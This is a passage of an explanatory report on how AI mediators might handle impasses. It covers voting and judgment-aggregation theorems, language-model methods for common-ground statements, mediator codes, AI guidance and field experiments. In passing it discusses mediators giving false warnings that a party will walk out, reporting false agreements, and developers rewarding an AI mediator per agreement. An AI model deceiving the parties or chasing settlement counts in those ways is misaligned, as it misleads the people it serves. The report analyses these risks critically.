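**Arrow's theorem.** In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. He required the following:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
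- No single member's preferences prevail in every case.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the conference example shows. Most other familiar rules fail the fifth, which is also the most disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of this condition have said surprisingly little to justify it.

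**The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.** Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always names one winner and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their way, or someone will sometimes do better by lying about their preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose fifteen people rank four drafts of a group statement, with four points for first place, three for second, and so on. One member ranks the drafts Y, X, Z, W. Six rank them X, Z, W, Y, and eight rank them Z, X, Y, W. Draft Z wins with 52 points to X's 51. If the first member instead claims to rank them X, Y, W, Z, draft X wins by 52 to 51, and that member prefers X to Z. The Borda count also breaks Arrow's fifth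 condition here, because the result between X and Z changes although nobody has changed their ranking of those two.

To lie successfully, the member would need to know roughly how the others had voted. An AI mediator can make this harder by keeping the rankings private until everyone has submitted one.

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows that respect for personal rights can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. In his example, two people called Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

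If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead. A rule that respects their rights and their shared preference therefore ranks the outcomes in a cycle.

In this paradox, Prude and Lewd could make a deal that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, and both would prefer that to the outcome without one. The deal may be hard to enforce because Prude would still rather not read the book. A mediator also has to consider whether to suggest that people bargain over such personal choices at all.

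**The List–Pettit theorem.** The same kind of problem arises with judgments about facts and policies. Suppose three residents are writing a joint statement about an old bridge. They agree that the town should repair it if and only if it is unsafe and the town can afford the work.

| Resident | Is it unsafe? | Can the town afford repairs? | Should the town repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
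| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each resident's views are consistent. An AI mediator that drafted the statement one sentence at a time, keeping whatever a majority accepted, would report that the bridge is unsafe, that the town can afford to repair it, and that the town should not repair it.

List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this is a case of a general theorem they proved in 2002. No procedure can always produce consistent group judgments and also meet a few modest conditions, which include treating all members alike and deciding every question in the same way. Groups can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. If the residents vote on the first two questions and accept whatever answer follows, the town repairs the bridge, but if they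 vote only on the last question, it does not. A mediator who chooses between these procedures therefore decides whether the bridge is repaired.

### What the theorems mean for a particular group

The political scientist William Riker and others have taken Arrow's theorem to show that the idea of a "will of the people" is incoherent. It would be a mistake to argue similarly that no compromise can be fair because no rule is. Arrow proved that every rule breaks at least one of his conditions for some possible set of preferences. A particular group lacks a fair compromise only if every option is unacceptable to at least one member, given the preferences the members actually have. The theorem holds even for a committee whose members all want to meet in Bergen, and who therefore have an option everyone accepts.

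The rules in Arrow's theorem use only the order in which people rank the options. A mediator can also ask how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the cities from 0 to 10.

| Member | Athens | Bergen | Cork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 15 |

These ratings fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but Bergen has the highest total and no rating below 5, while each of the other cities has a rating of 0. Arrow's result no longer applies if such ratings are comparable between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Whether they are comparable is debatable, since one person's 9 may be another's 6, and members who expect the mediator to add up the scores have a reason to exaggerate. Even so, discussing why Ana dislikes Cork might let the members reach a decision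 that a vote cannot give them.

Cycles also disappear when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose the three members must also decide how long the conference lasts. Ana wants two days and prefers three to four. Ben wants four and prefers three to two. Chloe wants three, then four, then two. Three days beats both alternatives by two votes to one.

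Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a winner. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle of the line. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone to the left, who together are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its left. Preferences over the three cities could not have been single-peaked, because the middle option would then have been nobody's last choice, and each city was somebody's last choice.

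Discussion may bring preferences closer to this pattern. In 2003 John Dryzek and Christian List argued that deliberation can give people's preferences enough shared structure to make a group decision easier, even if they do not become fully single-peaked. It can be enough for members to see the question in the same terms, for example as one about cost, even if they disagree about what is best. Deliberative polls survey people before and after they discuss an issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence from these polls as consistent with Dryzek and List's argument but calls for more research.

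However, a mediator who suggests how to frame the choice can influence the result. If the members judge the cities by cost, the mid-priced city may win, and if they judge them by travel time, another may. Even without a cycle, there may be no deal that all parties would accept. The buyer and seller of the house disagreed only about price, and no price suited both.

### Giving minorities a share of the veto

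Majority voting can produce a clear winner that a minority finds intolerable. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard for group statements, the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. This standard gives each part of a group the power to block options in proportion to its size.

Suppose there are n voters and m options. A coalition of t voters can block an option if all of them prefer the same s other options to it, and

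s/m > 1 − t/n.

A coalition with 30 per cent of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70 per cent of the options to that one. A coalition with 70 per cent of the voters needs to agree on only a little over 30 per cent of the options. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

Suppose five people are choosing among six drafts. Three rank them A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other two rank them in the opposite order. Draft A wins under majority voting and under the Borda count, although the minority ranks it last. The majority can block any draft if it prefers at least three others, which rules out D, E and F. The minority can block a draft only if it prefers at least four others, which rules out A and B. Only C is left, the majority's third choice and the minority's fourth.

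The group can find C if its members take turns striking out the draft they like least among those remaining. The majority strikes out F, E and D, and the minority strikes out A and B. The same procedure shows why the core is never empty when there are finitely many options. Suppose there are n voters and n + 1 options, so that one option survives. To block the survivor, t voters would all have to prefer some set of other options to it. But each of them struck out an option they liked less than the survivor, so the set can't include those t options or the survivor itself. That leaves at most n − t options, which is too few to block it. The argument still works with other numbers of voters and options if each voter receives an equal share of the vetoing power.

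With infinitely many options the core can be empty, for instance if the options are numbered and everyone always prefers a higher number. Chooi and colleagues add a small tolerance, ε, so that a coalition can block an option only if the share of options it prefers exceeds the usual threshold by more than ε. Some options then always survive. To apply this to statements written by a language model, they replace the fraction s/m with the probability that the model produces a statement the coalition prefers. A mediator can then sample statements, pick voters at random and ask each to remove their least favourite. The number of questions needed for a given ε and level of confidence does not depend on the size of the population.

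This makes the core depend on the model that writes the statements. If voters are evenly split between two statements and the model produces one of them 60 per cent of the time, only that one is in the core. But suppose the model usually writes neutral summaries, and one in every hundred of its statements insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult, it can win under the Schulze rule, which picks any option that beats all the others in pairwise votes. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, uses this rule to choose among its drafts. Under the proportional veto core, any group with more than 1 per cent of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all the neutral summaries.

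Chooi and colleagues tested several methods on simulated voters, whose opinions a language model generated from descriptions of fictional people. Each method was given 20 of the 100 voters and 20 of the 100 statements. The statement it chose was scored by the smallest tolerance at which that statement entered the core, so zero is best. On abortion, the veto method averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze rule 0.0108. A count of first choices averaged 0.0865, which was worse than picking a statement at random. The researchers also had a language model write its own common-ground statement.

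| Method, on abortion | Mixed population | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model did reasonably well for a mixed population and badly for a conservative one. A developer who tests an AI mediator only on politically mixed groups could miss this problem. Real people may differ from simulated voters, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

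The core has a more basic limitation for a mediator who must decide whether a compromise exists. It depends only on how members rank the options against one another, so it always contains at least one, even if some members would rather have no statement. Suppose the group in the earlier example added "no statement" as a seventh option. If the two minority members preferred it to C but the other three ranked it last, C would still be the only option in the core. A mediator who called C a consensus would be reporting a false agreement. Mediators using this rule should therefore ask each member separately whether the chosen text is better than no statement.

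### Several statements instead of one

A group that has to describe its views, but not act on them immediately, can use several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for writing a short list of statements that represents a divided group, using a language model. If the list has k statements for n people, each statement represents about n/k of them.

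The standard of balanced justified representation is meant to prevent the list from ignoring any sizeable group that agrees. If at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher, then at least one of them must be assigned to a statement they rate 5 or higher. The same must hold for every other rating level. The standard does not promise that every member of the group will be satisfied.

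The method builds the list one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, it first picks the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside and repeats with the other 80. To see why this meets the standard, suppose that 20 people all rate some statement at 5 or more. When the method first assigns one of them, all 20 are still available, so it could choose their statement. Whatever it chooses must therefore have at least 20 ratings of 5 or more, so the person it assigns rates that statement at least 5.

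This proof assumes that the language model finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. Fish and colleagues tested an imperfect version by collecting the views of 100 US residents on abortion and producing five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then matched 100 new people to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that the same model wrote from a single prompt. The improvement was modest, but with either list, a few paragraphs captured the views of most people in a sharply divided group.

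Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to allow for model errors and statements of different lengths. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would mention everyone but make the group look evenly divided, so their standard gives nine-tenths of the available words to the majority view. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow.

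An AI mediator could use such a list when it cannot find a statement that all members accept. The list avoids a false agreement and accurately shows the members where they differ. They still need a decision rule or further talks to decide what to do about the bridge or where to hold the conference.

### Should an AI system's objectives be uncertain?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues from impossibility theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every outcome with certainty. The argument relies on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about comparing populations of different sizes. Eckersley does not rely on Arrow's theorem because he thinks some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems.

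Arrhenius showed that any complete ranking of possible populations leads to at least one conclusion that most people find hard to accept. One such conclusion is that, for any population of very happy people, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In the proofs, several plausible principles together produce a cycle, much like the one among the three cities.

Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons undecided, or giving only a probability that one outcome is better than another. At least two comparisons in a cycle must stay undecided, because if only one did, the others would imply an answer to it. If probabilities are used and three principles form a cycle, the principles cannot all be satisfied, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a chance of a third or more of being violated,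 or 1/n or more in a cycle of n principles.

One can answer this argument by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does when he defends the larger population of barely happy people. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about which conclusion to accept. A harder problem is that an uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking people, choosing at random and searching for a better option, and concedes that none is ideal.

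The theorems apply only indirectly to mediation because the people involved are usually the same whatever they decide. If the group is fixed and its members' welfare can be compared, rules such as maximizing total welfare rank every outcome without a cycle. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, but does not prove that they must occur. Unlike a system that must decide alone, an AI mediator that cannot tell which of two outcomes is better can explain the difference and let the parties choose.

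## What mediators' professional rules require at an impasse

Professional bodies for human mediators have written rules for what to do when the parties cannot agree. Most of these rules let the mediator stop, and some require the mediator to inform or consult the parties first. The rules give much less guidance on how to judge whether a settlement is unlikely.

### When a mediator may stop

The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* (2004) binds only those who choose to adopt it. UNCITRAL (2018), the UN's commission on trade law, wrote a model law on commercial mediation that countries can enact. Hawaii State Judiciary's *Concluding Mediation* is part of the state's guidelines for mediators. Two institutions that administer disputes also have rules on impasse: the Stockholm-based SCC (2025) and ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, in its *Termination of the Mediation*.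 The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution.

| Text | When the mediator may stop | What the mediator does for the parties |
|---|---|---|
| European Code | Continuing is unlikely to bring a settlement | Must inform them |
| UNCITRAL | Further efforts are no longer justified | Consults them, then makes a declaration |
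| Hawaii | A reasonable agreement is unlikely, or the parties cannot or will not take part meaningfully | Should tell them that they may withdraw at any time |
| SCC | Further efforts are unlikely to resolve the dispute | Makes a declaration to them |
| ICSID | There is no likelihood of resolution | Notice summarises the procedural steps |
| Model Standards | No rule on unlikely settlements | May recommend another process, such as arbitration |

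Of the guidelines covered here, only Hawaii's discourage a mediator from continuing after the parties reach an impasse. The mediator "should not prolong unproductive discussions" that would cost the parties money or cause them distress.

The wording matters when a settlement is unlikely but valuable. Suppose a deal would be worth $50,000 in the earlier example, where each round of mediation cost $1,000. After three failed rounds, the chance that three more will produce a settlement is about 14 per cent. Under the European code, the mediator must tell the parties that a settlement is unlikely and is allowed to stop. But the next round has an expected gain of about $3,550, so further efforts still seem justified under UNCITRAL's wording. The European code also lets the mediator continue, since the duty to inform applies either way. The mediator can give the parties the odds and let them decide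 whether to pay for another round.

Neither the European code nor UNCITRAL's model law requires a mediator to give reasons for stopping, and the parties need not give any for leaving. The mediator can therefore stop without revealing confidences. Suppose the house buyer and seller have privately told the mediator that their limits are $225,000 and $240,000. If the mediator announces that no price will work, the buyer learns that the seller will not accept $225,000. The Model Standards forbid a mediator from passing on anything said in a private session "directly or indirectly" without consent. UNCITRAL's model law protects only what a party specifically asks the mediator to keep confidential.

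Saying only that more talks don't seem worthwhile reveals less, because the mediator could have many reasons for thinking so. But if the parties knew that an AI mediator always stopped when their stated limits failed to overlap, they would learn something about each other's limits whether it stopped or continued. To avoid revealing this without consent, the mediator could ask both parties at the start for permission to say whether their limits overlap.

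### What mediators try first

When a joint session stalls, the mediator will usually meet with each party separately. In private, a party may admit that it could still change its final offer, or raise a concern it did not want the other side to hear.

The mediator can also test each party's outside option. It might ask a plaintiff who expects to win which evidence could fail, how long the trial will take and what will be left after legal fees. Slaw's *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column for Canadian lawyers, suggests similar questions about any estimate from an AI: what it assumes, what it leaves out and what would change it. Such questions might lead to a settlement in a lawsuit where both sides overrate their chances. In the house sale, they might show that the seller's rival offer is less firm than the seller thinks.

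Narrowing the issues means settling the ones the parties can agree on, so that they argue only about the rest. If nothing more is possible, a partial agreement at least shortens the trial. But narrowing can remove possible trades. If a builder and a client make a final agreement early on about who will repair the roof, they cannot later exchange that repair for a lower bill.

If a gap remains, the mediator may use a "mediator's proposal". The mediator writes down complete terms, gives them to each party separately and sets a deadline. Each party answers yes or no in confidence and cannot amend the terms. If both say yes, they have a deal. If either says no, the mediator tells them only that there is no deal.

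Suppose a plaintiff demands $90,000, the defendant offers $40,000, and the mediator proposes $60,000. If the plaintiff accepts and the defendant refuses, the defendant never learns that the plaintiff would have taken $60,000, so the plaintiff can go back to demanding $90,000. The plaintiff does learn that the defendant refused. UNCITRAL also bars both sides from using the mediator's proposal, or a party's willingness to accept it, as evidence in court.

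A mediator's proposal resembles the fixed price in bargaining theory, which parties have no reason to respond to dishonestly. This holds for the proposal only if it is the last step, since a party who expects a better one after refusing has a reason to refuse. The parties also have a reason to mislead the mediator beforehand, because the mediator bases the terms on what they have said.

Mediators tend to wait until late in the talks before proposing a settlement, although UNCITRAL allows a proposal at any stage. A proposal is premature while the parties are still making concessions on their own, or while the mediator knows too little to choose terms that both might accept. If either party refuses, the proposed figure stays in both parties' minds, and whoever disliked it may suspect the mediator of favouring the other side.

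A refusal is also weak evidence that no compromise exists, because it rules out only one set of terms. For example, a proposal that covers only the price of a house will fail if the deal depends on the moving date.

### Is an impasse the mediator's fault?

Some mediators believe an impasse is usually a failure of their own skill. They reason that the parties came because they wanted to settle, so a mediator who had asked better questions or kept them talking for another hour would have found a deal. Ghosh's experiment, in which delayed offers led to more impasses, fits this view.

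One reply is that a mediator can only find deals that exist, and private information keeps even the best mediator from finding all of them. Another is that the parties are free to refuse a deal. The Model Standards treat withdrawal as part of a party's right to decide for itself, and forbid mediators to undermine that right for reasons such as "higher settlement rates, egos, increased fees" or outside pressure. A mediator who sees every impasse as a personal failure will find that rule hard to follow.

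The belief is useful if it makes mediators check whether they have searched thoroughly before they stop, but it does harm when it becomes a measure of their performance. The Model Standards advise mediators against fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement. A developer who rewards an AI mediator for each agreement creates much the same incentive.

### Whether the mediator may give an opinion

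A mediator can also try to break an impasse by judging the merits. In 1996 the American law professor Leonard Riskin published a grid that sorted mediators on two scales. One ran from facilitative to evaluative. The other ran from mediators who treat the problem narrowly, as a legal claim, to those who also consider the parties' wider business and personal interests.

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love replied that "evaluative mediation" was a contradiction in terms. They argued that a mediator who judges the merits helps one side and so stops being neutral, and that parties who expect a judgment will try to win over the mediator instead of talking openly to each other. They added that parties who want an opinion can get one from a different neutral person. Defenders of evaluation answered that people cannot choose well between settling and suing without some idea of what a court would do, and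 that many cannot afford a lawyer to tell them. In 2003 Riskin replaced the terms "facilitative" and "evaluative" with a measure of how far a mediator directs the parties, partly because a mediator can both facilitate and evaluate.

Waldman (2026) explains in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* that American rules have since become more permissive. In 1999 North Carolina told mediators never to express an opinion on a proposal, but they may now give one as a last resort if a party asks. California lets mediators say how the law applies to a dispute but not what position a party should take. In Florida mediators may discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a case but may not predict how the particular judge will decide it.

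The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) allows lawyers who act as mediators to predict a court's ruling but not to tell a party that a settlement is in its best interest. In Waldman's example, the mediator may say that a court would probably award between $250,000 and $500,000, but not that the party would therefore do well to accept $400,000. Waldman, who is also a mediator, doubts that this distinction matters much, because the opinion still lets mediators give truthful information that makes it obvious whether to accept.

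By the same reasoning, a lawyer-mediator should presumably not tell a party that it would be better off walking away. If no compromise existed, an AI mediator that followed this rule would help each party compare the best available terms with what it could get without an agreement, and let the party judge which is better.

An opinion on the merits helps only if the parties disagree about what a court would do. It would not help the house buyer and seller, whose outside options do not depend on a court. Experiments would have to measure how often such opinions lead to settlements.

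Under Formal Opinion 518, according to Waldman, a mediator may also report that a party calls its offer final, but may not endorse that claim knowing it to be false. Falsely warning that the other side is about to walk out, as the mediator in Kydd's model is tempted to do, would seem to break the same rule. A ban on such lies gives the parties some reason to believe a mediator's warnings, although breaches are hard to detect because mediation is confidential.

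### When the mediator becomes the arbitrator

The parties may also ask the mediator to decide the dispute. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a mediator may not arbitrate the same dispute, or another dispute arising from the same or a related contract, unless the parties agree. The Model Standards require the mediator to explain what the change of role means and get the parties' consent. They also forbid calling another procedure "mediation" to gain mediation's legal protections.

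The main difficulty with a mediator becoming the arbitrator is what they have already heard in private. Suppose the plaintiff has told the mediator that they need money quickly and would accept $50,000. That figure has no bearing on what the defendant owes, but the arbitrator may find it hard to ignore. If the defendant has privately accused the plaintiff of something, the plaintiff cannot respond because they never heard the accusation.

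Parties who expect the mediator to arbitrate their dispute if mediation fails will say less during the mediation, so the mediator will find fewer of the possible deals. Consenting to this arrangement, known as med-arb, does not remove the problem, because the parties still have a reason to be guarded.

Hong Kong's arbitration law requires an arbitrator who has mediated without success to disclose to all parties any confidential information that is material to the case. The parties can then respond to it, but they have even more reason to withhold information during the mediation. Another solution is for the arbitrator to hear the case and seal a written decision before mediating, then open the decision only if the mediation fails. Nothing said in the mediation can then affect the decision, but the parties have to pay for a full hearing even if they settle.

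The simplest solution is to appoint a different arbitrator, who must then learn the case from the beginning. Some services now offer arbitration by AI, which could make this cheaper. The developer could give the decision to a new copy of the mediating model that has the parties' formal submissions but not their private messages. The parties would need proof that the new copy had no access to those messages. They might also learn from the mediating copy how the new copy was likely to rule, which could help them settle but could also make the favoured party refuse to compromise.

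### How declaring an impasse can favour one side

Ending a commercial mediation can have legal effects. For example, UNCITRAL offers countries an optional clause that pauses the time limit for suing while the mediation lasts. An impasse can have much larger effects under US labour law.

Most private employers in the United States must bargain in good faith with a union that represents their workers, but neither side has to agree to anything. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks this duty if it changes pay or working conditions on its own while still negotiating them with the union. Once the two sides reach a lawful impasse, however, the employer may impose terms it offered before then.

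Suppose workers earn $30 an hour, the union asks for $32, and the employer's last offer is $28. The employer must keep paying $30 until there is an impasse, after which it may pay $28 without the union's consent. The employer therefore benefits from a finding of impasse, and the union benefits if the talks go on.

The finding about whether a deal is possible can also help to make one impossible, because it changes what the employer can pay without one. Before the finding, an employer that would otherwise have to keep paying $30 gains from a deal at $29.50. Afterwards, it can pay $28 without a deal, so it will refuse $29.50 unless it fears a strike or wants something else from the union.

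An employer declares an impasse at its own risk. The union can challenge it before the National Labor Relations Board, which decides, rather than a mediator, whether a lawful impasse exists. If the employer was wrong, the Board can order it to restore the old terms and repay the workers. In *Taft Broadcasting* (1967), the Board listed factors to consider: the history of bargaining, the parties' good faith, the length of the talks, the importance of the disputed issues, and how both sides understood the state of the talks at the time. None of these factors requires proof that no deal exists. Even a lawful impasse can be temporary, and the duty to bargain returns if circumstances change enough to make progress possible.

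The law is also meant to keep mediators out of such arguments. In *NLRB v. Joseph Macaluso* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's refusal to make a government mediator testify about whether an employer and a union had reached an agreement. The court reasoned that mediators who gave evidence for one side would no longer seem impartial. An AI mediator in pay talks should be careful about using the word "impasse", because the employer could quote it to justify imposing its terms. It can instead say that the session ended without an agreement, which both sides already know.

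### What professional guidance on AI covers

Guidance on AI in mediation mostly concerns human mediators who use AI as a tool. McLaughlin's *AI and Mediation* (2026) describes the International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) as the first instrument dedicated to the subject. These voluntary guidelines list possible uses, set out risks and ways to manage them, and include a sample statement for telling others that AI is in use.

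The British Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells mediators to check AI output, obtain clients' consent and rely on their own judgment. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* also require human judgment and oversight. Neither covers when to end a mediation. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026) mentions impasse only in a list of tasks that AI must not take over from the mediator, and it gives no test for when to stop.

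The Singapore guide does include prompts that could help when talks are stuck. One is for generating at least ten options, such as instalments, future business or an apology, when the parties are far apart on a lump sum. Another is for putting an angry statement into calmer language without turning "a genuine deadline or condition into something vague". Polite rewording can lead to a false agreement. If "we will sue unless you pay by Friday" becomes "we would value prompt payment", the other side may think it has more time than it does.

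SMC also tells mediators not to enter private admissions or settlement positions into any AI tool without the parties' consent and a clear, audited arrangement with the provider. Without this information, an AI can suggest options but will struggle to judge whether a deal is possible. Slaw rates the use of AI as high-risk both for analyzing outside options and for mediators' proposals, and would allow AI-written proposals only in a mediator's private preparation. McLaughlin raises a question that the evidence cannot settle: if a mediator presents an AI's proposed settlement almost unchanged, has the AI only helped with preparation, or has it intervened in the mediation?

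Some bodies accept a larger role for AI. UMass Amherst reports that ISO 32122, a 2025 international standard for online disputes, lets providers use AI to automate parts of a mediation if they disclose this and have procedures for human oversight. In Britain, the Civil Mediation Council was still asking mediators in July 2026 what guidance they needed.

The older codes are therefore more useful on this point for an AI mediator that works without a human. A developer can design it to tell the parties when a settlement looks unlikely, to avoid false warnings and to keep private messages private. It is less certain that the AI can end a mediation, because UNCITRAL's model law defines a mediator as a "third person" and a court might not accept a program's declaration as that of a mediator. It is safer for the AI to say that more talks are unlikely to help and let the parties formally end the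 mediation, which the model law allows any of them to do by notifying the others.

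## Experiments with human parties and mediators

A code of conduct may allow a response to an impasse that does not work, so researchers have also observed how people react to different approaches by mediators. They have studied mediators who can decide the case if talks fail, mediators who offer opinions, and offers of money for something one side holds sacred. Researchers rarely know whether a deal was possible in a real dispute, so most of their evidence bears only indirectly on disputes where no deal is possible.

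### Adding a power to decide

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, varied what would happen if mediation failed. At a community mediation centre, they randomly assigned disputants and mediators to one of three procedures:

- mediation alone, after which the hearing simply ended
- med-arb with one person, who mediated and then decided the case
- med-arb with two people, in which someone who had not attended the mediation decided the case

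The centre was in Buffalo, New York. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) reports that most of the parties were neighbours, relatives, friends or former lovers, and that typically one had asked the city court for a warrant against the other. Trained volunteers mediated while two observers sat in a corner and coded what everyone said. The experiment covered 36 hearings, about 12 for each procedure.

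The parties did more problem solving and were less hostile and competitive when the mediator would also decide the case than in mediation alone. When someone else would decide it, their behaviour fell between these two.

Under both forms of med-arb, the parties could lose control of the outcome, but they had a reason to impress the mediator only when the mediator would also be the arbitrator. Med-arb with a separate arbitrator produced part of the improvement, so the prospect of a binding decision seems to matter in itself, and the wish to look reasonable may account for the rest. But mediators were also less involved when they knew that someone else would decide, which could explain part of the difference between the two forms.

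These results concern how people behaved during the hearings. With about 12 hearings per procedure, the experiment was too small to compare settlement rates reliably, and the difference between nine settlements under one procedure and six under another could easily be chance. The researchers also tried to measure satisfaction and compliance, but many disputants refused to fill in questionnaires and were hard to reach months later.

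*Putting the Cart Before the Horse* (Conlon, Moon and Ng, 2002) compared med-arb with arb-med, in which the arbitrator seals a decision before mediation begins. Disputants using arb-med settled during mediation more often than those using med-arb, and their settlements produced a larger total gain for the two sides.

A plausible explanation for the higher joint benefit is that the pressure leads the parties to solve problems together. No argument can change a sealed decision, so they can influence the outcome only by working with each other, whereas in med-arb they can still hope to win over the arbitrator. Pressure alone does not easily explain the benefit, because people who fear a ruling may accept a poor deal, while a larger total gain requires useful trades, like the one over early possession in the house sale.

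*Med-Arb and Arb-Med* (Lu, 2022) calls arb-med "profoundly counterintuitive" at first glance because of the cost of a full hearing, but software could make it cheaper. The dispute that the parties settled before looking at ChatGPT's recommended figure worked similarly, although that figure would not have bound them.

The prospect of a ruling can also discourage settlement. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* explains that uncertainty about what an arbitrator will decide gives parties a reason to settle but also allows unrealistic hopes of winning. In a laboratory experiment by Bigoness, pairs who bargained without a third party settled more contracts than pairs under any form of third-party intervention.

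A further problem arises when no possible deal would be better for both parties than walking away, because med-arb replaces the option of walking away with a ruling. For instance, if the house buyer and seller had agreed to be bound by an arbitrator, they might settle at $232,500 to avoid the risk of a worse ruling. That false agreement would count as a success in the experiments above. A higher settlement rate under med-arb therefore does not show that the mediator found compromises that ordinary mediation had missed.

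### Mediators who offer opinions

A mediator with no power to decide a case can still press a view on the parties. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016), a study Lorig Charkoudian led for the Maryland courts, examines the effects of this. Observers sat in on 116 cases, including small claims and landlord-tenant disputes, and coded what the mediators said. The 269 participants answered questions before and after the session, and the researchers reached 114 of them again an average of 4.3 months later. They also checked court records after a year.

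About half of the cases (57 of 116) ended in an agreement. The researchers sorted the mediators' behaviour into three groups and separately measured the share of time spent in caucus (private meetings with one side). They then looked for links between these measures and what happened afterwards, adjusting for factors such as the parties' attitudes and whether anyone had called the police.

| What the mediator did more of | On the day | Later |
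|---|---|---|
| Asked for the parties' own solutions and summarised them | More agreements; parties felt less controlled by the mediator | Parties more often said they had changed their approach to conflict; fewer cases returned to court for enforcement |
| Reflected emotions and interests | Parties felt more able to talk and make a difference | No significant link |
| Offered opinions and solutions | No significant link | Parties were less satisfied with the outcome and less often changed their approach to conflict |
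| Met the parties separately | Parties felt more pressured and less satisfied; no significant link with agreement | Parties felt less able to talk and make a difference; more cases returned to court for enforcement |

The result for opinions seems to support the critics of evaluative mediation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers did not assign mediators to styles at random, so a mediator may have offered an opinion because the talks were going badly. They also could not adjust for whether a good deal was available. They defined "opinion" very broadly, to include not only views on the dispute but also stories from the mediator's own life, praise for both parties, and finishing someone's sentence. The link between opinions and later dissatisfaction is based on 87 people and is only just statistically significant, in a study that tested many outcomes.

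The study leaves open whether offering opinions affects settlement. Its estimate is so imprecise that a one-point rise in the score for offering opinions could cut the odds of agreement by more than half or double them.

The link between asking for solutions and reaching agreement has a different weakness, because the category included summarising what the parties had agreed and handing them a written agreement. Mediators do these things mostly when a deal is in sight, so some of the link comes from how the category was defined. The lower rate of return to court is harder to explain this way, because the analysis also accounted for whether the parties had agreed.

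The study also gives some reason to doubt that a signed agreement is a good measure of success. People who had reached an agreement were more satisfied on the day, but months later agreement had no significant link with any of the attitudes measured. Agreement may still have practical benefits. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared mediation and settlement conferences with trial and found that cases settled in these processes were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year.

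Private meetings look better in the Buffalo data. Welton and colleagues found that disputants proposed something new in 5.6 per cent of their speaking turns in private, compared with 3.2 per cent in joint sessions. In private they also swore and shouted less, but they criticised the other side's behaviour more, perhaps because the other side was not there to contradict them. Private meetings may produce more ideas while leaving the parties with less sense that the result is their own.

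This matters for an AI mediator that exchanges messages with each party separately, because its whole mediation is in effect a caucus. In the Maryland study, the parties spent on average only 8 per cent of the time in private meetings, and never more than 71 per cent, so there is no data on mediations in which the parties never meet.

### Values that parties refuse to trade

In *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation* (1995), Pruitt concluded from ten years of research that arguments over abstract principles of right and wrong made mediation harder. Sacred values, which people say they would not give up for any benefit, are an extreme case of such principles.

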